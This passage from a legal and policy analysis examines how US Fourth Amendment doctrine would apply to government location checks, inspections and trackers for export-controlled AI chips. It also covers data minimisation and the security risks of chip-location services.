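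| Receive a location report from the chipmaker | No | Weak for a fixed commercial chip | Probably not a search, but less certain if officials ordered the report |
| Make a chip reply over a network | Probably not | Unsettled | Arguable, with the government ahead if the law requires chips to answer |
| Enter a data centre without consent | Yes | Yes, outside public areas | A search |
| Hide a tracker in a shipment | Yes, unless the owner consented | Depends on where officials follow it | Often a search without consent |

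The nearest precedent on registers is *People v Bushey*, in which the New York Court of Appeals held that a driver has no expectation of privacy in the information that the state's vehicle database links to a number plate. A chip register is similar, because officials would be reading declarations that the owner had made to them under the law. The reasoning does not cover an official's demand to look through records that the owner keeps in its own office, because those are the owner's papers and not part of a government database.

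Whether a report from the chip's maker involves a government search depends on why the maker sent it. If Nvidia looks at its own records, becomes suspicious and tells BIS, the government has not conducted a search. A government order to hand over the records is more likely to count as one. Justice Samuel Alito argued in his *Chatrie* dissent that courts did not traditionally treat orders to produce documents as searches, but the majority answered that the Court had already rejected this view in *Carpenter*.

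Having officials tell Nvidia what to collect is even riskier. Gorsuch cites the established rule that a private company's search can count as the government's if the company acts as the government's instrument or agent. If Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for American customers at the Commerce Department's request, a customer could argue that Nvidia was acting for the government.

Making a chip reply is the hardest of the five to classify. In *Jones* the Court said that electronic signals sent without trespass would fall under the *Katz* test, so a challenge from a landmark server is probably not a physical intrusion. The company's best precedent is *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which police pointed a heat-sensing camera at a house from outside. The Court called that a search because the police had used technology to learn about the inside of a home. But a data centre is not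 a home, and if the declaration was true, officials would learn from the reply only what the company had already declared.

A law requiring chips to respond to queries would help the government, much as the rule about visible VINs did in *Class*. But Congress can't make something public merely by ordering people to reveal it. In *Class* the Court first found that the authorities were "amply justified" in requiring a visible number, and it would probably want a comparable reason for requiring chips to respond. If officials required the company to install government software on its servers to enable the responses, a court might also compare that with attaching a tracker to a car. Using functions that the chip already had when the company bought it would be legally safer.

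Entering the server hall without consent is a search even if the officers only read labels. Many data centres rent space to several companies, which complicates consent. The landlord can usually admit officials to the lobby and shared corridors, but it generally can't consent to a search of a tenant's locked cage. To search the cage, officials would need the tenant's consent, a warrant or an exception to the warrant rule.

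### Trackers hidden in shipments

In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of AI chips that they thought smugglers might divert to China. This method needs no reply from the chip. Maritime Professional's *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025) carries the report, which relies mostly on unnamed sources. Two people in the supply chain said that a 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and inside the servers. BIS typically takes part in such operations, and Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI may too.

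It is unclear whether the manufacturers knew about the trackers. Dell said it was not aware of any such government programme, and Super Micro would not discuss its security practices. Nvidia denied installing secret trackers in its products, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*. Smugglers knew to look for trackers, and two resellers in China told Reuters they regularly checked diverted servers for them. In a case that prosecutors brought that month, an affidavit quotes a message telling one defendant to look carefully for a tracker.

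Reason argues that, under *Jones*, the government needs either a warrant or the company's consent to track a shipment. That is a sensible rule for agents to follow, but it goes further than the Court did. The justices held in *Jones* that attaching a tracker to a suspect's car and using it was a search, but they did not decide whether every such search needs a warrant. The suspect also already had the car when the officers attached the tracker.

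Whether installing a tracker in a shipment is a search can depend on when it is installed. In *Karo*, agents had the beeper placed in a can of chemicals before the suspects received it, with the consent of the can's owner at the time. The Court held that neither installing the beeper nor delivering the can was a search or seizure of the suspects' property. If Dell agreed to a tracker while it still owned the servers, a later buyer would find it hard to object to the installation. The buyer would have a much stronger claim if agents opened the crate after the buyer owned it and nobody had consented.

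Officials can also carry out a search later, by following the signal. *Knotts* favours the government while the crate is on a lorry on a public road, though the *Chatrie* majority stressed that *Knotts* covered only a simple beeper. Under *Karo*, the monitoring is a search if the signal shows that a server is in somebody's house. A commercial warehouse falls between these cases, because the crate's movements reveal little about anyone's private life but agents could not have seen through the walls.

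According to one of Reuters' sources, agents sometimes install trackers with only administrative approval and sometimes get a warrant, which makes it easier to use the information as evidence in a criminal case. In 1985, customs officers had a search warrant when they intercepted a crate of Hughes Aircraft equipment at a Houston airport and put a tracking device in it.

A warrant is useful even if it later proves defective, because courts generally admit evidence that officers obtained by relying on one in good faith. The UNC School of Government expects the evidence against Chatrie to remain admissible under this good-faith exception, although the Supreme Court agreed with him that the police had carried out a search.

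## When US courts allow inspection without a warrant

If BIS officers enter the server hall in Ohio without consent and call the visit an inspection, the Fourth Amendment still applies, but what counts as reasonable can depend on the purpose of the visit. Inspectors checking compliance with regulations may need only a warrant that is easier to get than a police warrant, or a subpoena that the company can challenge. In a few trades they need neither. The closest cases to AI chips concern warehouses, mines, junkyards, hotels and boats.

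### An easier kind of warrant

Until 1967 the Supreme Court did not require warrants for safety inspections. Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases* traces the modern rules to two cases from that year. In *Camara v. Municipal Court*, a tenant refused to let housing inspectors into his home. In *See v. City of Seattle*, the owner of a commercial warehouse turned away a fire inspector. The Court held that inspectors need a warrant if the occupant objects. It thought it strange to protect people's property fully only when officials suspected them of a crime.

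An administrative warrant is easier to get than a criminal one. Inspectors can show that they chose a building under a general plan for enforcing the rules, instead of showing that the building probably breaks them.

This approach would suit chip checks well. Suppose BIS adopted a written plan to visit 50 randomly chosen data centres each year, plus any site with 1,000 chips where at least ten failed a remote test. A judge could approve a visit under that plan without evidence that anyone at the site had smuggled a chip. A criminal warrant would require much more than one failed test.

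In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court considered the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which let federal inspectors enter the work areas of almost any business without a warrant. The Court held that this violated the Fourth Amendment, partly because the Act covered so many businesses and partly because inspectors could choose whom to visit and when. It also expected a warrant requirement to cause little trouble, because most businesses would let inspectors in, and an inspector who was turned away could get a warrant without telling the owner and return unannounced.

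### The exception for closely regulated businesses

The Supreme Court allowed warrantless inspections of liquor sellers in 1970 and gun dealers in 1972. It reasoned that people who enter such heavily regulated trades, called "closely regulated" businesses, can expect little privacy from inspectors.

In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Court also allowed warrantless inspections of mines. Federal law required inspectors to make unannounced visits to underground mines at least four times a year and to surface mines at least twice. If a mine owner refused entry, the government had to ask a court for an order, and the owner could object there.

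The facts of *New York v. Burger* (1987) are closer to a chip check. Police inspected a junkyard that dismantled cars, copied the identification numbers on vehicles and parts, and found that some were stolen. New York law allowed the inspection without a warrant. The Court upheld the law and confirmed three conditions for inspecting a closely regulated business in this way:

1. The government has a substantial interest behind the regulatory scheme.
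2. Inspectors need to be able to act without a warrant for the scheme to work.
3. The scheme is an adequate substitute for a warrant. It must tell owners to expect inspections, and limit when and where inspectors may go and what they may examine.

The business must also be closely regulated, so an inspection law that meets these conditions can still fail if it covers a business that is not.

### Hotels and the chance to object

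In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a city rule that required hotels to record details such as each guest's name, car and method of payment. Hotels had to show these records to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine.

The Court struck down the duty to show the records on demand, by five votes to four. It held that an owner must have a chance at precompliance review, which means asking a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before facing a penalty for refusing it. According to Little's *Opinion analysis*, most government inspection programmes now have to offer this review.

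The Court did not think this would burden the police much. An officer can issue an administrative subpoena, typically a simple form, without probable cause to believe that the hotel has broken a rule. A judge or administrative official reviews it only if the owner objects. An officer who reasonably suspects that the owner will alter the records can guard them until the hearing.

Los Angeles argued that any delay would give hotel owners time to falsify their records. The Court replied that the police could get a warrant without notifying the owner. The Court did not question the city's power to make hotels keep the records. A law requiring data centres to keep an inventory of their AI chips would therefore be legally much safer than one requiring them to show it to any officer on demand.

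### Trucks, lobster boats and charter boats

Three federal appeals courts have ruled on laws that require businesses to carry location devices. Like a compulsory remote chip check, these devices report to the government automatically, or keep a record for it, without an inspector entering the premises.

| | Trucks | Lobster boats | Charter boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Seventh Circuit, 2016 | First Circuit, 2025 | Fifth Circuit, 2023 |
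| What the device records | Time, approximate location and whether the engine is running | Time and position, once a minute while moving | Position, at least once an hour |
| Closely regulated? | Yes | Yes, because the lobstermen conceded it | No, according to two of three judges |
| Result | Rule upheld | Rule upheld | Rule set aside, mainly on other grounds |

The truck devices help enforce limits on driving hours. In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, Inc. v. United States Department of Transportation* (Seventh Circuit, 2016), truckers argued that the devices violated the Fourth Amendment. The court found that trucking was closely regulated and that the rule requiring the devices met the *Burger* conditions. Federal law had limited truckers' hours since 1935, so the government could point to about 80 years of regulation. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the truckers'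 appeal in June 2017, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2017).

Maine's rule covers lobstermen with federal permits. Their devices must report the boat's location whenever it is in the water, even on a private trip, though only every six hours when it is moored. The data help officials manage the lobster population and protect endangered whales. The First Circuit rejected a lobsterman's challenge to the rule in *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025).

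The parties conceded much of what a court would have to decide in a chip case. Maine accepted that the tracking was a search. The lobstermen accepted that their industry was closely regulated, and the court refused to let Thompson withdraw that concession on appeal. Both sides also agreed that the tracking was an administrative search and that Maine had a substantial interest in managing the fishery. The court therefore had to decide only whether the tracking met the second and third *Burger* conditions.

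On the second condition, Thompson argued that Maine did not need such constant tracking, because it could collect positions less often or only in federal waters. The court answered that searching without a warrant had to be necessary, but Maine's method only had to serve its purpose reasonably. On the third condition, the court noted that the devices sent only time and position and left nothing to an officer's discretion. The rule set no daily time limit on tracking, but lobstermen could haul their traps at almost any hour.

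The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that this gives agencies too much freedom, because once a court accepts that some warrantless inspection is necessary, an agency could choose continuous tracking even if occasional visits would do. Cato also noted that a warrant for a GPS tracker lasts at most 45 days under federal rules and 60 under Maine law, while tracking under Maine's regulation has no end date. The Manhattan Institute, another think tank, argued that *Burger* allows inspections but not continuous surveillance.

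Cato's point about time limits is sound, because a substitute for a warrant should not easily allow more than a warrant would. The point applies less strongly to a chip that stays in its rack.

### The Fifth Circuit's different answer

Owners of small charter boats in the Gulf of Mexico challenged a similar tracking rule in the Fifth Circuit case *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce* (2023). Two of the three judges found that charter fishing was not closely regulated. They saw no history of warrantless searches of charter boats, which account for only about 0.2 per cent of annual fishing in the Gulf. They refused to rely on the stricter regulation of commercial fishing.

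The Fifth Circuit's decision conflicts with *Thompson* less than it first appears to, because charter fishing is a different business from commercial lobster fishing and the court expressly left the Fourth Amendment question undecided, although it had "serious concerns". The court set the rule aside because the fishing statute did not authorise it, and because the agency had neither justified its costs nor responded to privacy objections.

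The government's lawyer could not name any charter captain who had misreported a trip, so the judges saw little value in collecting the same information again by GPS. BIS would have a better answer for AI chips, because it could point to Sun's guilty plea in the Super Micro case.

The costs also differ. Each charter owner had to spend $3,000 on a device and $40 to $75 a month on service, out of an average income of about $26,000 a year. Landmark servers would cost an estimated $12.50 a year per chip at most, a tiny fraction of the chip's price. Commerce would still have to answer comments about privacy when it wrote a rule. In the charter case, several commenters said the tracking violated the Fourth Amendment, and the agency replied only that it would keep their data confidential.

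### What the denial of review means

The Supreme Court declined to hear Thompson's appeal on 5 October 2026. AP's *Supreme Court declines to hear the case of a lobster fisherman* reports that Maine can continue to collect the data, and cites an estimate that the rule affects about 1,200 lobstermen. The denial leaves the First Circuit's ruling in place but does not mean that the Supreme Court agrees with it.

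The Court may have refused to hear the case for reasons unrelated to whether the ruling was right. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Brief in Opposition* argued that the case was poorly suited to settling the law. Thompson wanted the Court to consider trespass, but he had not raised that argument in the First Circuit. Because he had conceded that lobster fishing was closely regulated, the lower courts had never examined whether it was.

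The ruling therefore binds federal courts in Maine and the rest of the First Circuit, but not in Ohio or Texas. A data centre in Texas would be under the Fifth Circuit, which defines industries narrowly. One in Ohio would be under the Sixth Circuit, which found in 2018 that dealers in precious metals were closely regulated. Courts in different states could rule differently on the same national inspection programme until the Supreme Court took a case.

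### Whether AI chips are closely regulated

A court would first have to decide how to define the industry. The Fifth Circuit warned against defining an industry too broadly, because almost every company belongs to some heavily regulated sector. A company that exports AI chips needs licences, while a data centre in Ohio that buys the same chips and keeps them does not. A court could therefore allow warrantless inspection of one but not the other.

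There is a reasonable case for treating exporters as closely regulated. They may need permission for each sale, and BIS can already demand their records and inspect their shipments. An exporter who applies for a licence to sell 1,000 AI chips should expect BIS to want to know where the chips are.

Courts may allow warrantless inspection of AI chips even though chip regulation is new. The gun law that the Court considered in 1972 was recent too. In *Dewey*, the Court said that strictly requiring a long history of regulation would have "absurd results", because new industries that posed great hazards would escape inspection. The government would argue that advanced AI chips pose such a hazard, since it already restricts their export to keep them from strengthening China's military.

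Lower courts have treated more industries as closely regulated than the Supreme Court has. The Cato Institute lists 25, including taxidermy, funeral homes, the sale of rabbits, and foreign trade zones, where companies keep goods under customs supervision. Foreign trade zones are probably the closest of the 25 to chip exporting. Cato compiled the list to argue that the exception to the warrant requirement had grown too large, and the Supreme Court could agree.

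The argument against is also strong. In *Patel*, the Court noted that it had recognised only four such industries in 45 years: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. It had added none since 1987. The Court also said that hotels, unlike these four, posed no inherent danger, even though criminals sometimes used them. A chip owner could make much the same argument about AI chips, since most run ordinary commercial software.

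Appeals courts disagree about how much it matters whether an industry is dangerous. The Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits treat danger as one factor among several, while the Eighth seems to require it. In *Thompson*, the First Circuit left open whether *Patel* had changed the test for closely regulated industries.

Export controls also cover far more than AI chips, so a court that called every exporter closely regulated would create a very broad exception. The rules for chips are narrower, but they date only from 2022 and have changed often. For example, the AI Diffusion Rule lasted about four months. A company could reasonably argue that such rules gave it little idea of what inspections to expect.

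Congress also cannot make an industry closely regulated just by passing an inspection law. The Court remarked in *Patel* that the city "wisely" did not claim that its inspection rule had itself made hotels closely regulated. If the Court had accepted that claim, a legislature could remove the warrant requirement for any business by ordering warrantless inspections.

An exporter that holds licences for advanced AI chips could plausibly count as closely regulated, but BIS should not rely on winning that argument in every court. A data centre that only uses chips inside the United States probably does not count today. That could change if Congress required it to register its chips and report their movements, and those duties had been in force for some years before the first case reached court.

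A different rule applies to chips that are about to leave the country. Courts have long allowed customs officers to search goods at the border without a warrant, regardless of how closely the government regulates the exporter.

### The three *Burger* conditions for chips

If a court treated an AI chip business as closely regulated, the first condition, a substantial government interest, would be the easiest to meet, because preventing restricted chips from reaching a foreign military clearly qualifies. But the interest has to support the specific scheme officials are enforcing. It supports checking an exporter's shipments more directly than it supports weekly checks on a US university that has never exported anything.

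The second condition gives different results for remote checks and visits. Weekly checks on a million chips would total 52 million a year, too many for any court to review one by one. The government could also argue, as Maine did, that owners who switch their own trackers on and off may distort the data. A chip owner could answer that one warrant might cover every chip at a site for several months.

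It is harder to show that officials need to visit without a warrant. If BIS wanted to inspect 1,000 American sites a year and 95 per cent of the companies consented, it would need about 50 warrants, or roughly one a week. BIS could get them without telling the companies, so the visits could still be a surprise.

The government would have a stronger case for inspecting a warehouse of boxed servers, since a lorry could empty it overnight. But the police may sometimes guard a place while they apply for a warrant, and many states let judges consider applications by telephone. The government would have to explain why these options were not enough. It might be able to do so for a distributor with ten small warehouses, but probably not for a data centre with 10,000 installed chips.

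Whether the third condition is met depends on how Congress or BIS writes the rules. A rule that let officers inspect any chip at any time would probably fail, because it would give them the same freedom to pick targets that troubled the Court in *Barlow's* and *Patel*. A regulation would be much closer to the mining law that the Court upheld in *Dewey* if it limited each site to four visits a year, had a computer choose the dates, and specified which identifiers inspectors could read.

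Automatic location checks fit this requirement well because every chip can get the same check on the same schedule. The June text of the Chip Security Act, however, would let Commerce verify chips abroad in any manner it considered appropriate. If Congress used the same wording for chips in the United States, a company could object that the law set almost no limits on how Commerce checks them.

### Four legal routes

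| Route | What officials need | How the company can object | Best use for AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent as a licence condition | The company's agreement | Refuse, and risk losing the licence | Exporters and buyers who need a licence |
| Administrative warrant | A judge's approval, often based on a general inspection plan | Challenge it in court, perhaps only after the visit | Surprise visits when a company refuses entry |
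| Subpoena with precompliance review | A written demand within the agency's powers | Ask for a neutral review before any penalty | Sales records and inventories |
| Warrantless inspection | A closely regulated business and all three *Burger* conditions | Challenge the inspection or the law in court | Routine checks, if courts accept that AI chips qualify |

Consent is the simplest basis for inspection when a company wants something from BIS, such as a licence. The licence can allow officials to visit a named warehouse twice a year and test the chips to confirm their identity. These terms make clear to both sides what the company has agreed to. They would not cover a search of customers' files.

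A company might still argue that BIS had forced it to agree. *Wyman v. James* (1971) gives the government some help, because the Supreme Court allowed officials to stop a welfare recipient's benefits if she refused a caseworker's visit to her home. Losing an export licence seems more like losing a benefit than going to jail. But Justia calls the decision "curious" and finds its reasoning unclear, so it would be unwise to base a whole inspection programme on it.

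The consent route is also of little use for the data centre in Ohio. The company needs no licence to keep its chips there, so BIS cannot make consent to inspection a condition of one.

BIS can already issue subpoenas, which work well for obtaining documents. But they are a poor way to stop a smuggler, because a company that objects could delay its response by weeks. Meanwhile, BIS could compare the seller's account with records from the chipmaker and the shipping company, which have less reason to hide the sale.

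Congress could adapt precompliance review for remote checks, for example by requiring BIS to send each data centre a written order to connect its chips to landmark servers. The company would have 30 days to object before any penalty applied, and one review could cover a year of weekly checks. No court appears to have decided whether a single chance to object is enough for so many automated checks, but giving companies one chance would be far better than giving them none.

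The administrative warrant looks like the best basis for visits in a domestic programme. Inspectors could still arrive unannounced, and they would not need evidence against a particular company. The warrant would also remain available if the Supreme Court later ruled that AI chips were not closely regulated, whereas that ruling could end a programme that relied only on warrantless inspection.

But a warrant cannot create a duty to register chips or show them to officials, so an inspector cannot enforce either duty at the Ohio company until the law imposes it.

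### When an inspection becomes a criminal investigation

Inspectors do not have to ignore a crime they discover during a lawful inspection. In *Burger*, the Court accepted that a state could fight car theft through both regulation and criminal law, and that inspectors might well find evidence for a prosecution. But the main purpose of an administrative search must be something other than ordinary crime control.

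In *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), a case about a suspicious fire, the Court explained when officials need a warrant and which kind. Firefighters could enter the building without a warrant to put out the fire, and could seize evidence of its cause while they were there. Officials who came back later to find the cause needed an administrative warrant. Once they had probable cause to suspect arson and wanted to return to gather evidence for a prosecution, they needed a criminal warrant.

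Suppose a BIS inspector lawfully visits a distributor's warehouse in California and opens five boxes that should hold AI servers. All five contain empty cases, and the labels show signs of heat damage. She can photograph the cases, note the serial numbers and pass her report to prosecutors. If agents then want to search the office computers for the names of the real buyers, they should get a criminal warrant. Her photographs would likely help them show probable cause.

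If FBI agents already suspected the distributor and asked BIS to add it to the next day's inspections to avoid applying for a warrant, a court could find that the inspection was a pretext and exclude the evidence. BIS would be in a much better position if its records showed that a computer had chosen the warehouse a week before anyone contacted the FBI.

Chip cases will often be harder to classify than fire cases, because moving a chip without a licence can lead to either a civil penalty or a prosecution. A BIS investigation may begin with a missing inventory report and end with an arrest. Stored location data add to the difficulty. In *Thompson*, the First Circuit declined to apply the Supreme Court's phone-tracking cases, partly because the police in them were looking for evidence of crime. If prosecutors routinely searched years of stored chip location data for suspects, the government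 would find it harder to rely on that distinction.

BIS could reduce the risk by deciding in advance when inspectors must stop and call a lawyer. A sensible point would be when they first want to enter a room, open a file or question an employee for a reason the inspection plan does not cover.

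## Keeping a check to identity and location

Inspectors in a server hall can see more than the inspection plan covers, so they need instructions about what they may examine. A remote check can be narrower if its software collects only the chip's identity and location, since that leaves no other data for anyone to misuse.

### What a compliance message needs

Suppose a chip in Johor replies to a landmark server in Singapore. The record of that check needs only:

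- the chip's identifier
- the time of the check
- the greatest distance at which the chip could be, or the country that this limit confirms or rules out
- a pass or a fail

The check should not collect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), training data, customer names or workload records, which show what a chip ran, when, and how heavily it was used. BIS may need customer names to enforce its remote-access rule, but it can ask for them separately. If it combined the two requests, every location check would also collect customer names.

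For most purposes, a regulator only needs to know which country a chip is in. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants any chip that leaves the United States "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to" (quoted in Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Whoever runs the landmark can send the regulator only the country and keep the exact timing in case of a dispute.

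If the rules allowed it, an owner could also make the measurement less precise by delaying the chip's reply. A 2 ms reply would place the Johor chip within 300 km of Singapore. A 10 ms reply would place it within 1,500 km, which still rules out mainland China. However, the delay would make a chip in its declared location more likely to fail the check when the network is busy.

Attestation can disclose more than a location check needs. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for locating chips through mobile networks, notes that Nvidia's attestation service also reports the state of a chip's firmware, its built-in software. Someone who stole those reports could use them to look for chips with known security flaws. The checker should therefore keep the result of the identity test and discard the rest.

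*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a secure processor beside each AI chip to hide detail. The processor would turn exact measurements into a broader signed claim, for example that a developer trained a model with less than a set amount of computing. A claim that a chip is in an allowed country could work the same way. But the processor could read everything going into and out of the chip, and its owners or regulators could update its rules, so a rule change could extend the check beyond identity and location.

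### What narrow data still reveal

Although a single record reveals very little, a year of records can reveal a company's plans. If 2,000 chips at a site reply in January and 20,000 reply in July, a competitor who saw the log would know that the company had added 18,000 chips, worth about $540 million at $30,000 each. The competitor could then estimate how large a model the company could train. Identifiers that disappear from one site and reappear at another would reveal a sale or a move.

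A regulator with a chip register already knows most of what a check might reveal, so the aim is to keep that information from everyone else who handles the data. A landmark operator could test a random sample of a few hundred chips without learning how many the site has. It could also pass the signed replies to the keeper of the register without learning which company owns which chip.

Fleet Intelligence would reveal far more than location. Its readings also cover networking and the connections between processors, according to Converge Digest, and Nvidia's dashboard can show chip use at each site. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by CAIS Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, accepts that power patterns could reveal when a company trains its models. A government that received all these readings would have something close to a workload record, even without opening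 customers' files.

Converge Digest also reports that the service works on Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but that its attestation covers only Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Hopper chips such as the H100 can attest by other means, but through this service Nvidia would receive an H100's performance data without the cryptographic proof of identity that a location check needs. Nvidia told Wccftech that its software can indicate which country a chip is in. A regulator could ask for only the country and the attestation, and refuse the other data.

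### Who should hold the results

Avellar and Grunewald propose that chipmakers set up the landmark servers. BIS would periodically ask exporters or owners to start a check, and the servers would record the results. BIS could instead run the landmarks itself, or have an independent auditor hold the data. In the comparison below, the retention periods and most of the appeal steps are suggestions.

| | Government measures | Maker measures and reports exceptions | Auditor holds the data |
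|---|---|---|---|
| What the government learns | Every result | Failures and signs of tampering | Failures, and which sites passed |
| What the maker learns | Nothing from the check | Every result, including for resold chips | Nothing from the check |
| How long to keep timings from passed checks | 30 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| How an owner contests a failure | A new measurement, then neutral review before any penalty | A complaint to the maker, then to BIS if the maker reported it | A second auditor, then review by BIS |

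The government's retention period is the shortest because prosecutors can search its records most easily. After the timings expire, the holder could keep the date the chip last passed and its usual reply time, which would be enough to notice a sudden change. The holder should keep records of a failure until the owner and the regulator have resolved it.

It would be quickest for the chipmaker to do the measuring, since Nvidia already runs a suitable service. But this would show Nvidia how fast its customers were growing, and some of them, including Google and Amazon, design competing chips. If Nvidia stopped supplying an owner because of a wrong result, the owner would also have little protection, since that would be a commercial decision.

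An auditor seems better for confidentiality, provided that BIS, not the chip owner, assigns auditors to sites. Until BIS has a system for accrediting auditors, the chip maker could run the checks under a rule that limits what it may collect and report.

CAIS Action Fund says that under the bill, companies would keep the data unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering, and agencies would get no live feed. The checks could be run that way, but the bill does not require it. The June text in Huizenga's amendment also sets no limit on how long Commerce may keep its own record of chips abroad.

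The June text would also apply two existing provisions of export law. The first keeps much of the information that companies give Commerce confidential, unless the Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. The second exempts Commerce's export-control work from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge an agency's decision in court. Owners could still bring constitutional claims, but they could not count on the usual court challenge, so Commerce should write an appeal process into its rule.

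### Lu's argument about encrypted data

In *Compute Monitoring* (Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, 2025), Lisa Lu argues that monitoring AI computing can become an unconstitutional search when it reaches customers' encrypted data. Lu's main example is a rule BIS proposed in January 2024, which would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. To judge what a model could do, a company might have had to examine the customer's data.

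Lu's argument has three main steps:

1. Customers who encrypt their data can reasonably expect privacy. Some courts have compared encryption to a locked container, and the largest cloud companies sell services designed to keep even their own staff out.
2. Customers do not lose that protection by storing the data with a cloud company. In 2010, for example, a federal appeals court held that people could expect privacy in emails held by their internet provider.
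3. If a law forces the company to look inside, the company may be acting for the government, and the Fourth Amendment then applies to what it does.

The first step is open to dispute. Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create a reasonable expectation of privacy because it resembles translating a message into another language. Defenders of encryption answer that anyone can learn a language, but only someone with the key can read an encrypted message. The Supreme Court has not settled the question. The defenders' answer seems stronger for modern encryption, which outsiders cannot realistically break by studying the message.

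Lu expects that collecting records of how much computing a customer bought or used would not count as a search under the Fourth Amendment, much as collecting dialled telephone numbers does not. But the Supreme Court's later *Chatrie* ruling on phone location data weakened the rule she relied on, so these records may now have more protection than she expected.

Most of her argument does not apply to a check that reads no workload, because such a check involves no decryption, but the part about who is acting for the government still matters. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned users' files for known images of child abuse. The law required Google to report such images if it found them, but not to look for them.

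By analogy, Nvidia would probably be acting for itself if it chose to run location checks on American customers and the law required it only to report failures. The argument that it was acting for itself would be much weaker if a law ordered it to run the checks.

Follow-up requests could also raise legal problems. Appeals courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant to open a file that a company's software has flagged but no employee has viewed. Suppose Nvidia's software reports that 40 chips in Ohio failed a location check, and BIS asks for the site's power and activity logs. Those logs would reveal much more than the failed check did, so BIS should treat the request as a new search and get separate legal authority for it.

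Lu's second argument is based on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people to speak. She thinks making cloud companies write software to break their own encryption would probably be compelled speech. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to bypass an iPhone's security, but the FBI got into the phone another way and the courts never decided the issue.

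A chipmaker would also have to write software for location checks. But that software would report a fact without breaking a promise to keep customers' data secret, so the First Amendment objection is much weaker. Lu advises governments to collect only objective measurements, but accepts that these may be of little use in judging how dangerous a model is. This drawback hardly matters for a rule about where chips may go.

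### The Clipper Chip and the backdoor objection

In 1993 the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper Chip, which encrypted calls and data but gave the government a way to decrypt them. Security experts called this a backdoor, and only one commercial phone used the chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group, cites the Clipper Chip as a warning against the Chip Security Act.

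In 1994, the AT&T researcher Matt Blaze found that users could forge the data field that officials needed for decryption and still use the chip's encryption. The group describes this flaw as one that allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor, but it actually let users keep the government out. The closest equivalent in a location check is a smuggler faking a reply, rather than a spy reading a customer's model. Still, the flaw shows that designers with a government's resources can miss a serious mistake.

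The group's other objections apply more directly. American government agencies, armed forces and hospitals may use the same chips that companies export, so an attacker who broke into the location service might find those chips or disable them. A flaw could remain in old chips for years. The group also feared a kill switch, and that fear had some basis because the 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress called for a study of ways to alter smuggled chips.

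CAIS Action Fund answers that a delay-based check differs from the Clipper Chip in three ways:

- It needs only a software update, whereas Clipper required new hardware.
- It cannot read data, whereas Clipper existed to let officials do so.
- Companies would run it openly, whereas Clipper was a classified government programme with secret algorithms.

The most important difference is in access to data. It holds for software that only signs challenges but is less clear-cut for broader monitoring software such as Fleet Intelligence. A software check is cheaper than a hardware one, but a later update could add functions to it. CAIS Action Fund also says that the Act forbids kill switches, but the June text does not.

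Some supporters told AI Frontiers that location functions are already common in consumer devices such as iPhones, which owners can disable remotely if stolen. That comparison may not reassure critics, who fear this kind of remote control. The two cases also differ in who benefits, because a phone's owner uses the function to protect her own property, while a government would use a chip's location to check on the chip's owner.

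CAIS Action Fund may overstate how much a check reveals about location. It says the method can place a chip within about 50 miles (80 km). Assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the landmark would have to receive a signed reply in little more than 0.5 ms, so it would have to be very close to the chip. In most places, a check could only narrow the chip's location to a much larger area, which is better for the owner's privacy but worse for finding a smuggled chip.

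### New targets for attackers

A location service that cannot read models still gives attackers new targets:

- The program on the server. A flaw in it could let an attacker into the machine. The server should start every connection itself, so that the data centre does not have to accept unexpected messages from the internet.
- The chip's key. An attacker who could make a chip sign any message might use the signature to pass off another machine as a secure one. Chips should sign location challenges in a format that no other service accepts.
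- The landmarks. A smuggler who controlled one could hide a missing chip, and a competitor could make an honest company fail.
- The records. A list of advanced AI chips and their locations would help a foreign intelligence service choose targets. Sensitive government sites could use on-site audits instead.

The damage from a false result depends heavily on how the system responds. *5G CATS* proposes building enforcement into the hardware, so that the system could act against a chip that failed to prove it was in an authorised place. A network fault or a jammed signal might then stop an honest data centre from working. If the system only reported the failure, the owner would just have to deal with a telephone call and perhaps a second test.

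Under the June text, Commerce must prioritise reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it develops later improvements to the checks. For the first round, consultation should only bring the checks into line with good practice on security and privacy. Commerce would do well to apply the stricter duty from the start, because the first version will probably run on the most machines before anyone has much experience with it.

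### What an outside code review could establish

Nvidia has published the source code of the Fleet Intelligence agent, so outsiders can examine it. For a location service, a useful review would have four parts:

1. Reviewers read the code to see what it collects, what it sends and which commands it accepts.
2. They build the program from the published code and confirm that it matches the one customers install.
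3. They run it on a test server for a month and compare what it sends with what the code should send.
4. They try to break into the server through it, and to make the chip sign something other than a location challenge.

Such a review could establish that a particular version sends only the permitted data and has no command for changing the chip, though it could not rule out remaining flaws. Published agent code also does not show what the chip's firmware or the maker's servers do. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence relies on its Remote Attestation Service to verify chips, so an auditor would have to inspect that service separately to learn what data it stores and who can see it.

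Each update would need a new review, at least of the parts that had changed. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design of their secure processor open to inspection, because rival governments would have to trust it. An export check needs less openness, but a regulator should not approve software that only its maker has examined.

### When a check has become a search of computing activity

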